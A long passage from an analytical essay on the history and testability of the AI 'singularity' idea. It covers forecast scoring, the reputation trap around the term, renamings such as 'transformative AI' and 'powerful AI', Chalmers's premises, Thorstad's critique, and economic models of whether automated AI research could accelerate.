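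The direction of the changes also matters, because a forecaster who knows that she will postpone her date next year should postpone it today. Over a long record, her changes should therefore not be predictable. Moving in both directions is a good sign for this reason, and Kokotajlo and Lifland have each moved their dates earlier, then later, then earlier again. Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 for decades. He may have been right all along, but keeping the same dates doesn't show that he has responded to evidence.

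Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median date can recede year after year. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in each year that it has not happened yet. The median wait is always about six and a half years, so every uneventful year pushes the median date back by a year. Michael Shermer's joke about the singularity always being ten years away would be almost true of this forecaster, even though she has made no mistake. But her probability for a fixed deadline should fall. At the outset she gives a 65 per cent chance that the event will happen within ten years. After five uneventful years she should give only 41 per cent for the same deadline, whereas a forecaster making excuses would still give 65.

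Finally, forecasters should publish their scores, including the bad ones. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast in the scenario were advancing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. They had expected AI to score 85 per cent on a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly exceeded the $18 billion they had predicted. AI's speed-up of AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

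Forecasters who grade their own predictions have some room to be lenient. One group reported that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in its original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error. A sceptic can reasonably use the lower figure, because readers saw the published curve.

Vague predictions are harder to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability Anthropic attaches to its forecast of extremely powerful AI, since some of the company's statements suggest more than 50 per cent and others do not. It expects the forecast to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. Loosely defined conditions also make a forecast harder to score. The latest *AI 2027* forecast reasonably assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but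 it should specify now how large a slowdown would excuse a missed prediction.

Shendruk (2026) compiles about 280 dated predictions of doomsday in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* and observes that warnings about AI now come more often with probabilities than with dates. A probability with a deadline can still be scored. A common method is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The November update gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If no such AI exists by then, a forecaster who said 65 per cent scores 0.42 and one who said 35 per cent scores 0.12. If it does exist, the scores are reversed. One result would not show which forecaster is better, but scoring a few dozen smaller predictions might.

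## How researchers distanced themselves from the word

Scientists could lose standing just by discussing the singularity. In 2012 Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, began planning what became Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), Price recalls telling Rees that people thought some of the subjects on their list were "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered. They decided to use Cambridge's good name as a "reputational counterweight" that might make the study of neglected risks, including those from AI, more respectable.

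### The reputation trap

Price calls the problem they faced a reputation trap. It begins when a subject gets a bad name, deservedly or not. Other scientists then avoid it, because anyone who approaches it with an open mind may get a bad name too. The people who work on it cannot repair its reputation, because their colleagues already think them disreputable and discount their evidence. Few scientists with a reputation to lose will even ask whether the subject deserves its bad name, because asking looks like taking it seriously.

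His example is cold fusion. On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop by passing a current through heavy water. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. In *Gatekeeping* (2026), Messinger, Metzler and Price quote the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who thought mainstream science had rejected the claim within five weeks, but they point to serious meetings on it as late as October.

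Price argues that scientists have neglected cold fusion since then on circular grounds. They ignore new experiments because they "know" that cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they know it because attempts to repeat the first experiment failed in 1989. But a failed replication is only a provisional reason to reject a claim, and new experiments could overturn that rejection.

Goodstein also noticed that cold fusion researchers could hardly ever publish in refereed journals, so outsiders did not check their work. The researchers felt under siege and avoided criticising one another, for fear of helping their opponents. In these conditions, he wrote, "crackpots flourish". A bad reputation can therefore lower the quality of the work until an honest outsider concludes that the reputation was always deserved, which makes it harder to escape.

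A bad reputation can also be accurate, as Price's own bets show. In 2011 he and a physicist friend bet a dinner on two startling claims from Italy. The friend had more trust in a respected team that reported particles travelling faster than light, and Price in Andrea Rossi, an engineer with a chequered past who said he had a working cold fusion reactor. The team's result was wrong because an optical lead had not been tightened. Rossi's backers refused to pay him an $89 million fee after a year-long test, and a demonstration in 2017 failed to persuade Price, who attended it. Price lost other bets in 2019, when three physicists judged that neither Rossi nor a rival company had shown cold fusion to be more likely than not.

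He replies that he needed a much lower figure, perhaps 5 per cent, to justify looking into a possible source of clean energy. This is his "big bang, low bar" principle applied to a missed benefit, and the judges were more open to it. Some of the critics who thought cold fusion fell short even of that came from Silicon Valley's rationalist community, where worry about AI was common and outsiders often dismissed it. (Price is not a neutral witness. He and his co-authors on *Gatekeeping* say that they hope to contribute to the field's history as well as write it.)

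The comparison with AI is closest on the isolation that Goodstein described. Fisher and Severini partly blame universities for the poor quality of the debate over long-run technological change. In their account, academics were dismissive of such questions, so enthusiasts had to discuss them without the "disciplining effects" of academic discussion and publication.

AI fits less well in other respects. Nobody announced an intelligence explosion that other laboratories failed to reproduce, so scientists who ignored the idea were not relying on a failed test. AI researchers also had a reputation to protect. By the late 1980s, Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014), their field had twice promised far more than it delivered, and "AI" had become "an unwanted epithet" even among academics and their funders. Researchers who had lived through that had good reason to avoid talking about machines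 surpassing humanity.

Cold fusion has since had a modest revival, with some government funding, but most scientists remain unconvinced. Meanwhile, the public could see AI improving, and in May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, then the most cited researcher in computer science, signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. By then AI was mostly out of the trap, if it had been in one.

### The AAAI panel

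In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel of 25, most of them leading AI researchers. AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, to respond to fears that people could lose control of intelligent machines, and to address the "myths and potential realities" behind those fears. It cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity as sources of the concern, along with films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories.

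The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. The chairs chose the place partly for that association, but in the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) were careful to limit the comparison. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem in the middle of a moratorium, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

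Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term challenges. The panel also discussed privacy, malicious software and legal liability. Despite the skepticism, members agreed that research into checking how complex systems behave was valuable. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a clearer account of its possible forms, so that researchers could work out how likely each was.

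Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities. They mentioned a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not explain it, so readers learn little about why the experts were calm. They also attributed the radical views to "futurists and science-fiction authors". The brief had named Good, who had worked with Turing, but the interim report mentions only Kurzweil and Asimov. Researchers in a reputation trap might be expected to introduce an idea through its least academic advocates. But the request for a better definition suggests that they were not in one, since people who think a subject is beneath them rarely ask for more research on it.

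Eden and colleagues included the panel's report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in their 2012 collection, with replies by the engineer Itamar Arel and by Vinge. Arel thought the panel's mood reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He warned that simply dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He also rightly drew attention to deep learning, then a niche and now the technique behind today's leading systems. Vinge agreed with several of the panel's points. Borrowing a prophet's phrase, he wrote that nobody had to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join the work, mostly for happy reasons.

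### Chalmers keeps the word

David Chalmers, well known for his work on consciousness, took up the subject after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) noted that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had mostly ignored an idea that ought to interest them. Good was an eminent academic, but few people appreciated his paper at the time. Discussion moved to internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky had helped to found. Chalmers suggested that "the highly speculative flavor" of the idea had perhaps put academics off. This leaves open whether they disliked the speculation itself or did not want to be associated with the people who discussed it.

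Chalmers kept the word "singularity" but gave it one meaning, Good's intelligence explosion, and set out the argument as numbered premises so that opponents could see what they had to deny. The paper drew a symposium of 26 commentaries, which Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*. According to the abstract of a reprint of *The singularity*, the original encouraged philosophers of mind to take the subject more seriously. The precise argument surely helped, but so did Chalmers's reputation, which could give a doubtful subject credibility, much as Price and Rees used Cambridge's name to do.

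### New names

Others gave up the word. In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to MIRI (2013), the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded and which had just acquired the Singularity Summit from the institute.

The deal explains why the institute dropped its old name, and its market research helps explain why the new one was so bland. Before the change, researchers told the institute they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". A supporter commenting on the LessWrong post *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* was glad to be rid of the word "singularity", which they said gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations". The institute said its mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human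 intelligence benefits society.

In his book the following year, Bostrom gave two reasons for avoiding "singularity". One was clarity, since people had used the word "confusedly in many disparate senses". The other was reputation, since it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He wrote instead of an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence, and said his case did not need "curve-fitting exercises". He had kept the ideas of Good's school, one of the three Yudkowsky described, and dropped those of Kurzweil's.

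Bostrom's book won over many readers. Writers had mostly confined the topic to conference papers and edited volumes, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called the book "by far the best work on these issues to date" in a review. But other readers still connected it with the older movement. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traced the book to ideas that Bostrom had encountered two decades earlier, when he joined the transhumanists, who expected a Singularity.

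A review in the magazine Pacific Standard put the missing word "singularity" back in its headline, *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*. The reviewer compared Bostrom's discussion of slow and fast "takeoffs" to disputes over whether the Rapture will come before or after the Great Tribulation. But the speed of a takeoff, unlike the order of events in Revelation, has practical importance because it determines whether anyone will have time to act. Engineers ask how quickly a reactor fault will develop for the same reason.

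Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a larger change. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a more detailed version, any one of three things would qualify:

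- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a change;
- AI that could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages;
- surveillance, weapons or other AI-based technology powerful enough to be the main cause of such a change.

A system could meet this definition even if it were not conscious and lacked many human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that some scholars had begun to use the term for this reason. It also gives an early example of plain language about extreme possibilities. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in a 1965 book that he expected machines that could replace people in any role in an organisation, and he discussed the effects in purely economic terms. Good's paper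 on ultraintelligent machines came out the same year.

A mild term such as "transformative" can mislead by understating the change it describes. Business writers apply the word to many technologies, and Open Philanthropy later had to publish a note explaining the "extremely large magnitude" of the change it meant.

"Artificial general intelligence" spread more widely because companies could adopt it as a goal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But the term soon had image problems too. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress that people often dismiss talk of AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", although the scientists and engineers building it are entirely serious. Economists tend to avoid all these terms and write about productivity and wages,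 even when they ask whether AI will transform the economy.

### Amodei's advice

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he and the company had said relatively little about the benefits of AI. He was put off by public figures, including company leaders, who talked about the world after AGI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see practical goals "in essentially religious terms", and he also wanted to avoid the baggage of science fiction. He disliked the term "AGI" and used "powerful AI" instead.

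In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei extended the advice to warnings. He asks readers to avoid "doomerism", which he defines as believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". In his view, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and their language and extreme demands made a backlash inevitable. By 2025, he writes, politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities than its risks. The timing fits his account, but he calls it an impression, and the money at stake and competition with China would have pushed politicians the same way. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, which is roughly the reception Amodei's advice was meant to secure.

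His disagreement with the "doomers" is partly about substance. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek control, because he thinks it mistakes a "vague conceptual argument" for proof. But he allows for faster progress than many writers who used the word "singularity" did. He reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next generation, and that AI might build its successor autonomously within one or two years. This is very close to Good's mechanism. Chalmers, who kept the word "singularity", said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

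Amodei's own prose is not especially plain either. He describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of Amodei's essay but objected that Amodei's advice on tone was an attack on people who speak plainly about the danger.

Price's warning about "epistemic slurs" helps to explain this objection. These are words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience" that express contempt for a person while seeming to describe a claim. "Doomer" can work in the same way. Amodei, unlike most people, defines his term, but his definition covers both a belief about probability and a style of thinking. Readers could therefore dismiss someone's calm estimate of a 90 per cent chance of disaster as religious. A writer can gain respectability by pointing to others who have less of it, but this makes it harder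 for those others to be taken seriously.

### Altman's singularity and the government's

Sam Altman, by contrast, used the word in the title of a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. It opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described the help AI was already giving AI researchers as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". But he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and he thought each new wonder would soon seem routine.

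Altman expects the 2030s to be wildly different in some respects, but his essay mainly assures readers that many ordinary expectations will still hold. Vinge had expected that they would not, so Altman keeps the word "singularity" but drops much of what Vinge meant by it. Amodei avoids the word but keeps most of the claim about growth. Altman also had less to fear from using the word than an academic would, since he ran a company with hundreds of millions of users.

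The US government has since applied a related word much more broadly. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order did not change the legal definition, so the new name covers everything the old one did, including programs that flag suspicious tax returns. Bostrom had chosen "superintelligence" for its precision, but readers of federal documents must now work out from context whether the term refers to a machine that outthinks all of humanity or to ordinary software such as an office chatbot.

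### Whether the new words changed the content

The table shows what each term requires, and whether using it commits the speaker to a runaway increase in speed.

| Term | Used by | What it requires | Runaway speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models fail | Yes |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom, 2014 | An intellect far beyond people's in nearly every field | No, though he thinks it plausible |
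| Transformative AI | Karnofsky, 2016 | A change as great as the industrial revolution | No |
| AGI | OpenAI, 2018 | AI that outperforms people at most valuable work | No |
| Powerful AI | Amodei, 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, in millions of copies | No, though he expects rapid progress |
| Singularity | Altman, 2025 | Superintelligence that arrives by gradual steps | Partly |
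| Super Intelligence | US government, 2026 | Any AI | No |

The newer terms let people say that they expect transformative AI but think an intelligence explosion is impossible, without first explaining which of several singularities they mean. None of the definitions in the table includes immortality or a purpose to history. But the definitions don't specify how likely these developments are or when they will come, and Fisher and Severini argue that the old assumptions survived in estimates of likelihood and timing.

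Fisher and Severini's main example is Bostrom. He set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and based his expectations about timing on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level AI was fairly likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini reply that singularitarian thinking was widespread among AI experts, so the surveys probably measured its influence. In their view, Bostrom still relied on the old assumptions, and the surveys gave those assumptions "an air of scientific credibility".

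The surveys had obvious weaknesses. Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller acknowledged that people who think AGI is a meaningful subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Karnofsky had similar doubts, and also suspected that most respondents were answering off the cuff.

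But this kind of selection can be partly measured. One group that Müller and Bostrom polled was the hundred most cited AI researchers, who had no special connection with the conferences. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050, compared with 2040 for the whole sample, so leaving out the enthusiasts moves the forecast about ten years later.

The low response rate has a limited effect too. Suppose that the 31 per cent who answered gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by mid-century, and that everyone else would have said zero. The average for everyone invited would still be about 15 per cent. This calculation accounts for people who didn't answer, but not for how the survey chose whom to invite. A 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues chose differently, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The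 researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

Fisher and Severini also cite evidence against their own premise. They quote Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher sympathetic to Kurzweil, who observed in 2007 that "the vast majority" of AI researchers remained deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's optimism. The AAAI panel was sceptical two years later. If most of the field rejected the singularity, its influence is a poor explanation for what the field's most cited members told Bostrom. Researchers could have absorbed the expectation while disliking the word, but then almost any forecast of human-level AI could count as a sign of hidden influence, and no survey could rule that influence out.

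The surveys also mattered less to Bostrom's argument than this criticism suggests. He used them to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. If they were worthless, those estimates would lose their support, but the rest of the book would change little. His reasons for thinking that superintelligence could follow human-level AI come from Good's argument about machines that design machines, which is open to other objections but doesn't depend on surveys.

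Karnofsky gave at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, based mainly on long technical discussions about recent progress and the remaining obstacles. This addresses the complaint about off-the-cuff replies, but it makes the problem of shared assumptions worse, because his main advisers were three friends, including Amodei, whom he had met through charity evaluation and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky warned that they were not a representative sample.

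In 2016 an outsider who doubted Karnofsky's estimate had little way to check it beyond asking who his friends were. Amodei's claims in 2026 are easier to investigate because they concern work that AI is already doing. If the companies allow it, researchers who have never shared his expectations can measure how much AI speeds up that work.

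## Restating fast AI progress as claims that can fail

Researchers can't learn much from measuring that speed-up until they say what result would prove them wrong. Nobody could disprove the claim that "progress will become incredibly fast", but a forecast that the next doubling of AI software will take less time than the last, with no extra chips or staff, could fail within a year. Since about 2010, some people who take an intelligence explosion seriously have tried to make their predictions more testable in this way.

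In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They try to keep this claim separate from claims about its consequences. They spend much of the paper on the dangers of such a decade, but they state that they are not arguing it would be worse than progress at the usual pace. They base the growth claim on the fact that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is, by their estimate, growing more than 500 times faster. Once the AI total rivals the human one, the combined total will grow at something like the AI rate. Accepting or rejecting this reasoning does not commit a reader to a view on how dangerous AI is.

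To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the history since 1925 into ten years, which puts the first atomic test in early 1927 and the moon landing in mid-1929. But there is no agreed way to measure a century's worth of progress, so people who had lived through such a decade could still disagree about whether the forecast had come true. Claims about AI research alone are easier to test, and Chalmers gives the clearest early statement of the reasoning behind them.

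### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
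4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is something that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost empty.

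Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he doesn't have to settle whether the machine would be conscious.

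The second premise holds if people reach AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. He notes that human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. He thought machine learning was extendible, because people could improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Developments since then support this premise. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and companies keep improving them in both ways.

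Good's explosion comes in with the third premise. Chalmers imagines a series of machines, each designed by the one before and more intelligent than it by some fixed ratio. The series continues only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. But if the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on, the series never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. In both series every machine designs a better one, so Good's observation that machines could do this is not enough to tell us which series we would get.

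Because some people doubt there is any single thing called intelligence, Chalmers also gave a version of his argument that doesn't depend on it. This version requires only an ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability (his example was programming) and a link between that ability and others that people care about. He listed three ways this could fail: the ability might stop amplifying itself, it might bring few other abilities with it, or people and machines might decide not to use it. He thought the third was the most likely.

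An opponent therefore knows which steps to attack. The dates are less useful, because Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Nobody now alive could use them to show that the whole argument had failed, so critics have to challenge the proportionality thesis instead.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the most thorough philosophical critique of the idea, treats the singularity as a claim that can fail. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude, and thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that this claim is false.

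Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis was that Turing, who was only somewhat more able than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer, so the example is weak evidence about intelligence. Both objections are right, and the thesis needs better support than Chalmers gave it.

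Thorstad objects that research has diminishing returns, comparing it to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but by the 2000s fewer than one. In the chip industry, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so handing them to machines will not remove it.

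The reply is that chips kept improving throughout those years because the industry put ever more money and people into research. In an intelligence explosion the researchers are themselves software, so every improvement to the software enlarges or improves the workforce. Progress then speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and Thorstad does not compare the two rates. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), each doubling of total spending on hardware research has historically gone with about seven halvings of the cost of computing, though Forethought warns that this figure may be too high. Research on chips, Thorstad's own example, became much less productive, but the returns were still large enough that a workforce made of chips, had one existed, could have kept accelerating. This reply does not refute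 Thorstad's warning that even a mild decline in returns adds up over many cycles.

His objection from bottlenecks is partly arithmetical. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and one-tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In AI research, the part that cannot speed up might include building power stations and waiting for experiments to finish.

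Even if the speedup is limited to tenfold, a year of AI progress at the present pace would take about five weeks. The part of the research that is hard to automate may also shrink as researchers learn to automate more of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes its bottlenecks, although they add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Thorstad's argument therefore gives reason to think a runaway process is less likely, but it doesn't show that progress would stay near its current speed.

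The signatories of Chan and Winter's paper suggest how far opinion has moved. They include Geoffrey Hinton, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Some members of that panel wanted a definition of an intelligence explosion, and the paper gives one: an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

### The feedback condition

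Forethought uses a toy example to compare the growth of the workforce with the growing difficulty of the problems. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of ideas make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. In this case, progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time.

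If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the researchers finish the second in 1.5 months and the third in a little over one. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up in this one because each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before.

Economists express the same condition with a number, *r*, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. For capability to double, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The work needed for each doubling is therefore 2^(1/*r*) times the work needed for the last. Twice as large a workforce does it, so the time changes by a factor of

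2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When it is above 1, each takes less time, and if nothing else intervened, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, as in von Foerster's population model.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Improvement in software before progress is ten times faster |
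|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Never happens |
| 1.0 | The same | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | About 3,200-fold |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | About 130-fold |

The last column follows from the same formula. Each doubling of the software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1 − 1/*r*), so the pace has risen tenfold once the software has improved by a factor of 10^(*r*/(*r* − 1)). At *r* = 1.2, that means a millionfold improvement on the same chips, if *r* stays constant. An estimate barely above 1 is weak support for an explosion, because a small decline in returns along the way would end the acceleration, but someone who hears that *r* is "above 1" might conclude that an explosion is coming.

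An *r* below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Forethought works through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still becomes about thirty times better in just under a year.

The published estimates of *r* mostly come from counting researchers in a field and comparing their growth with the growth in efficiency. Forethought reports results that the research group Epoch AI obtained in this way:

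| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from trial and error with less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

For image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of the five, the uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raises its overall estimate to 1–4 because these studies leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after the main training. It then lowers the estimate to 0.5–2 because an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are reasonable guesses, but they are as large as the effect they are meant to correct, and the final range includes both progress that dies out and progress that accelerates sharply.

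Chan and colleagues rely on a newer analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other obstacle appeared.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula depends on four assumptions, all of them doubtful: AI does all the research, doubling the software doubles the useful research effort, *r* stays constant, and neither chips nor training time limits progress.

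Researchers made the discoveries used to estimate *r* while computing power was growing enormously. If they made those discoveries because they could run bigger experiments each year, many AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would discover much less. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this with data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024, by estimating how easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. The estimate depends on which experiments researchers need to run. If they need experiments near the scale of the largest current systems, which get more expensive every year, the estimate is close to zero, meaning that extra researchers would add very little without more computing power.

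Forethought thinks researchers could work around a shortage of computing power. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, so small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because small-scale results may be little help in predicting what works at the frontier.

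Training time is a more mechanical limit. A large training run can take three months or more, and if every new generation needed one, no generation could be finished in a week. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could cut the training time to a third and still give the new system ten times as much effective training. Training time would then delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, provided that the gains continue.

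The assumption that one number can describe the software is less obvious but just as important. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes more efficient software, which lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips, from more capable software, which lets AI do research tasks it couldn't do before. If none of the copies can tell a promising experiment from a pointless one, a company running a million of them may be no closer to automating its research than it was with a thousand.

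Finally, *r* must eventually fall to zero, because there is a physical limit to what research can get out of a given set of chips. Forethought sees no reason to think that this limit is just above human ability. That seems right, but nobody knows how far above human ability the limit is or how soon *r* would begin to fall.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop the assumption of full automation. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms affect the rate of new discoveries in two ways. The direct effect is usually weak because the easy ideas have already been found. The indirect effect is that better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find the next algorithms. Acceleration sustains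 itself if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent through the two effects combined.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 per cent. The indirect effect is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4 per cent, and the total of 0.8 per cent is below the threshold for acceleration. If AI then takes on more of the research, so that the 0.5 becomes 1, the total reaches 1.2 per cent and progress accelerates. A company can therefore be below the threshold one year and above it the next. It can also automate all its research and stay below the threshold if the direct effect is weak enough. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, and Cunningham and colleagues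 quote the line as an example of the mistake of assuming that automation guarantees acceleration.

They also roughly estimated how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their figures, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived. So the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues also put the industry below the threshold but approaching it.

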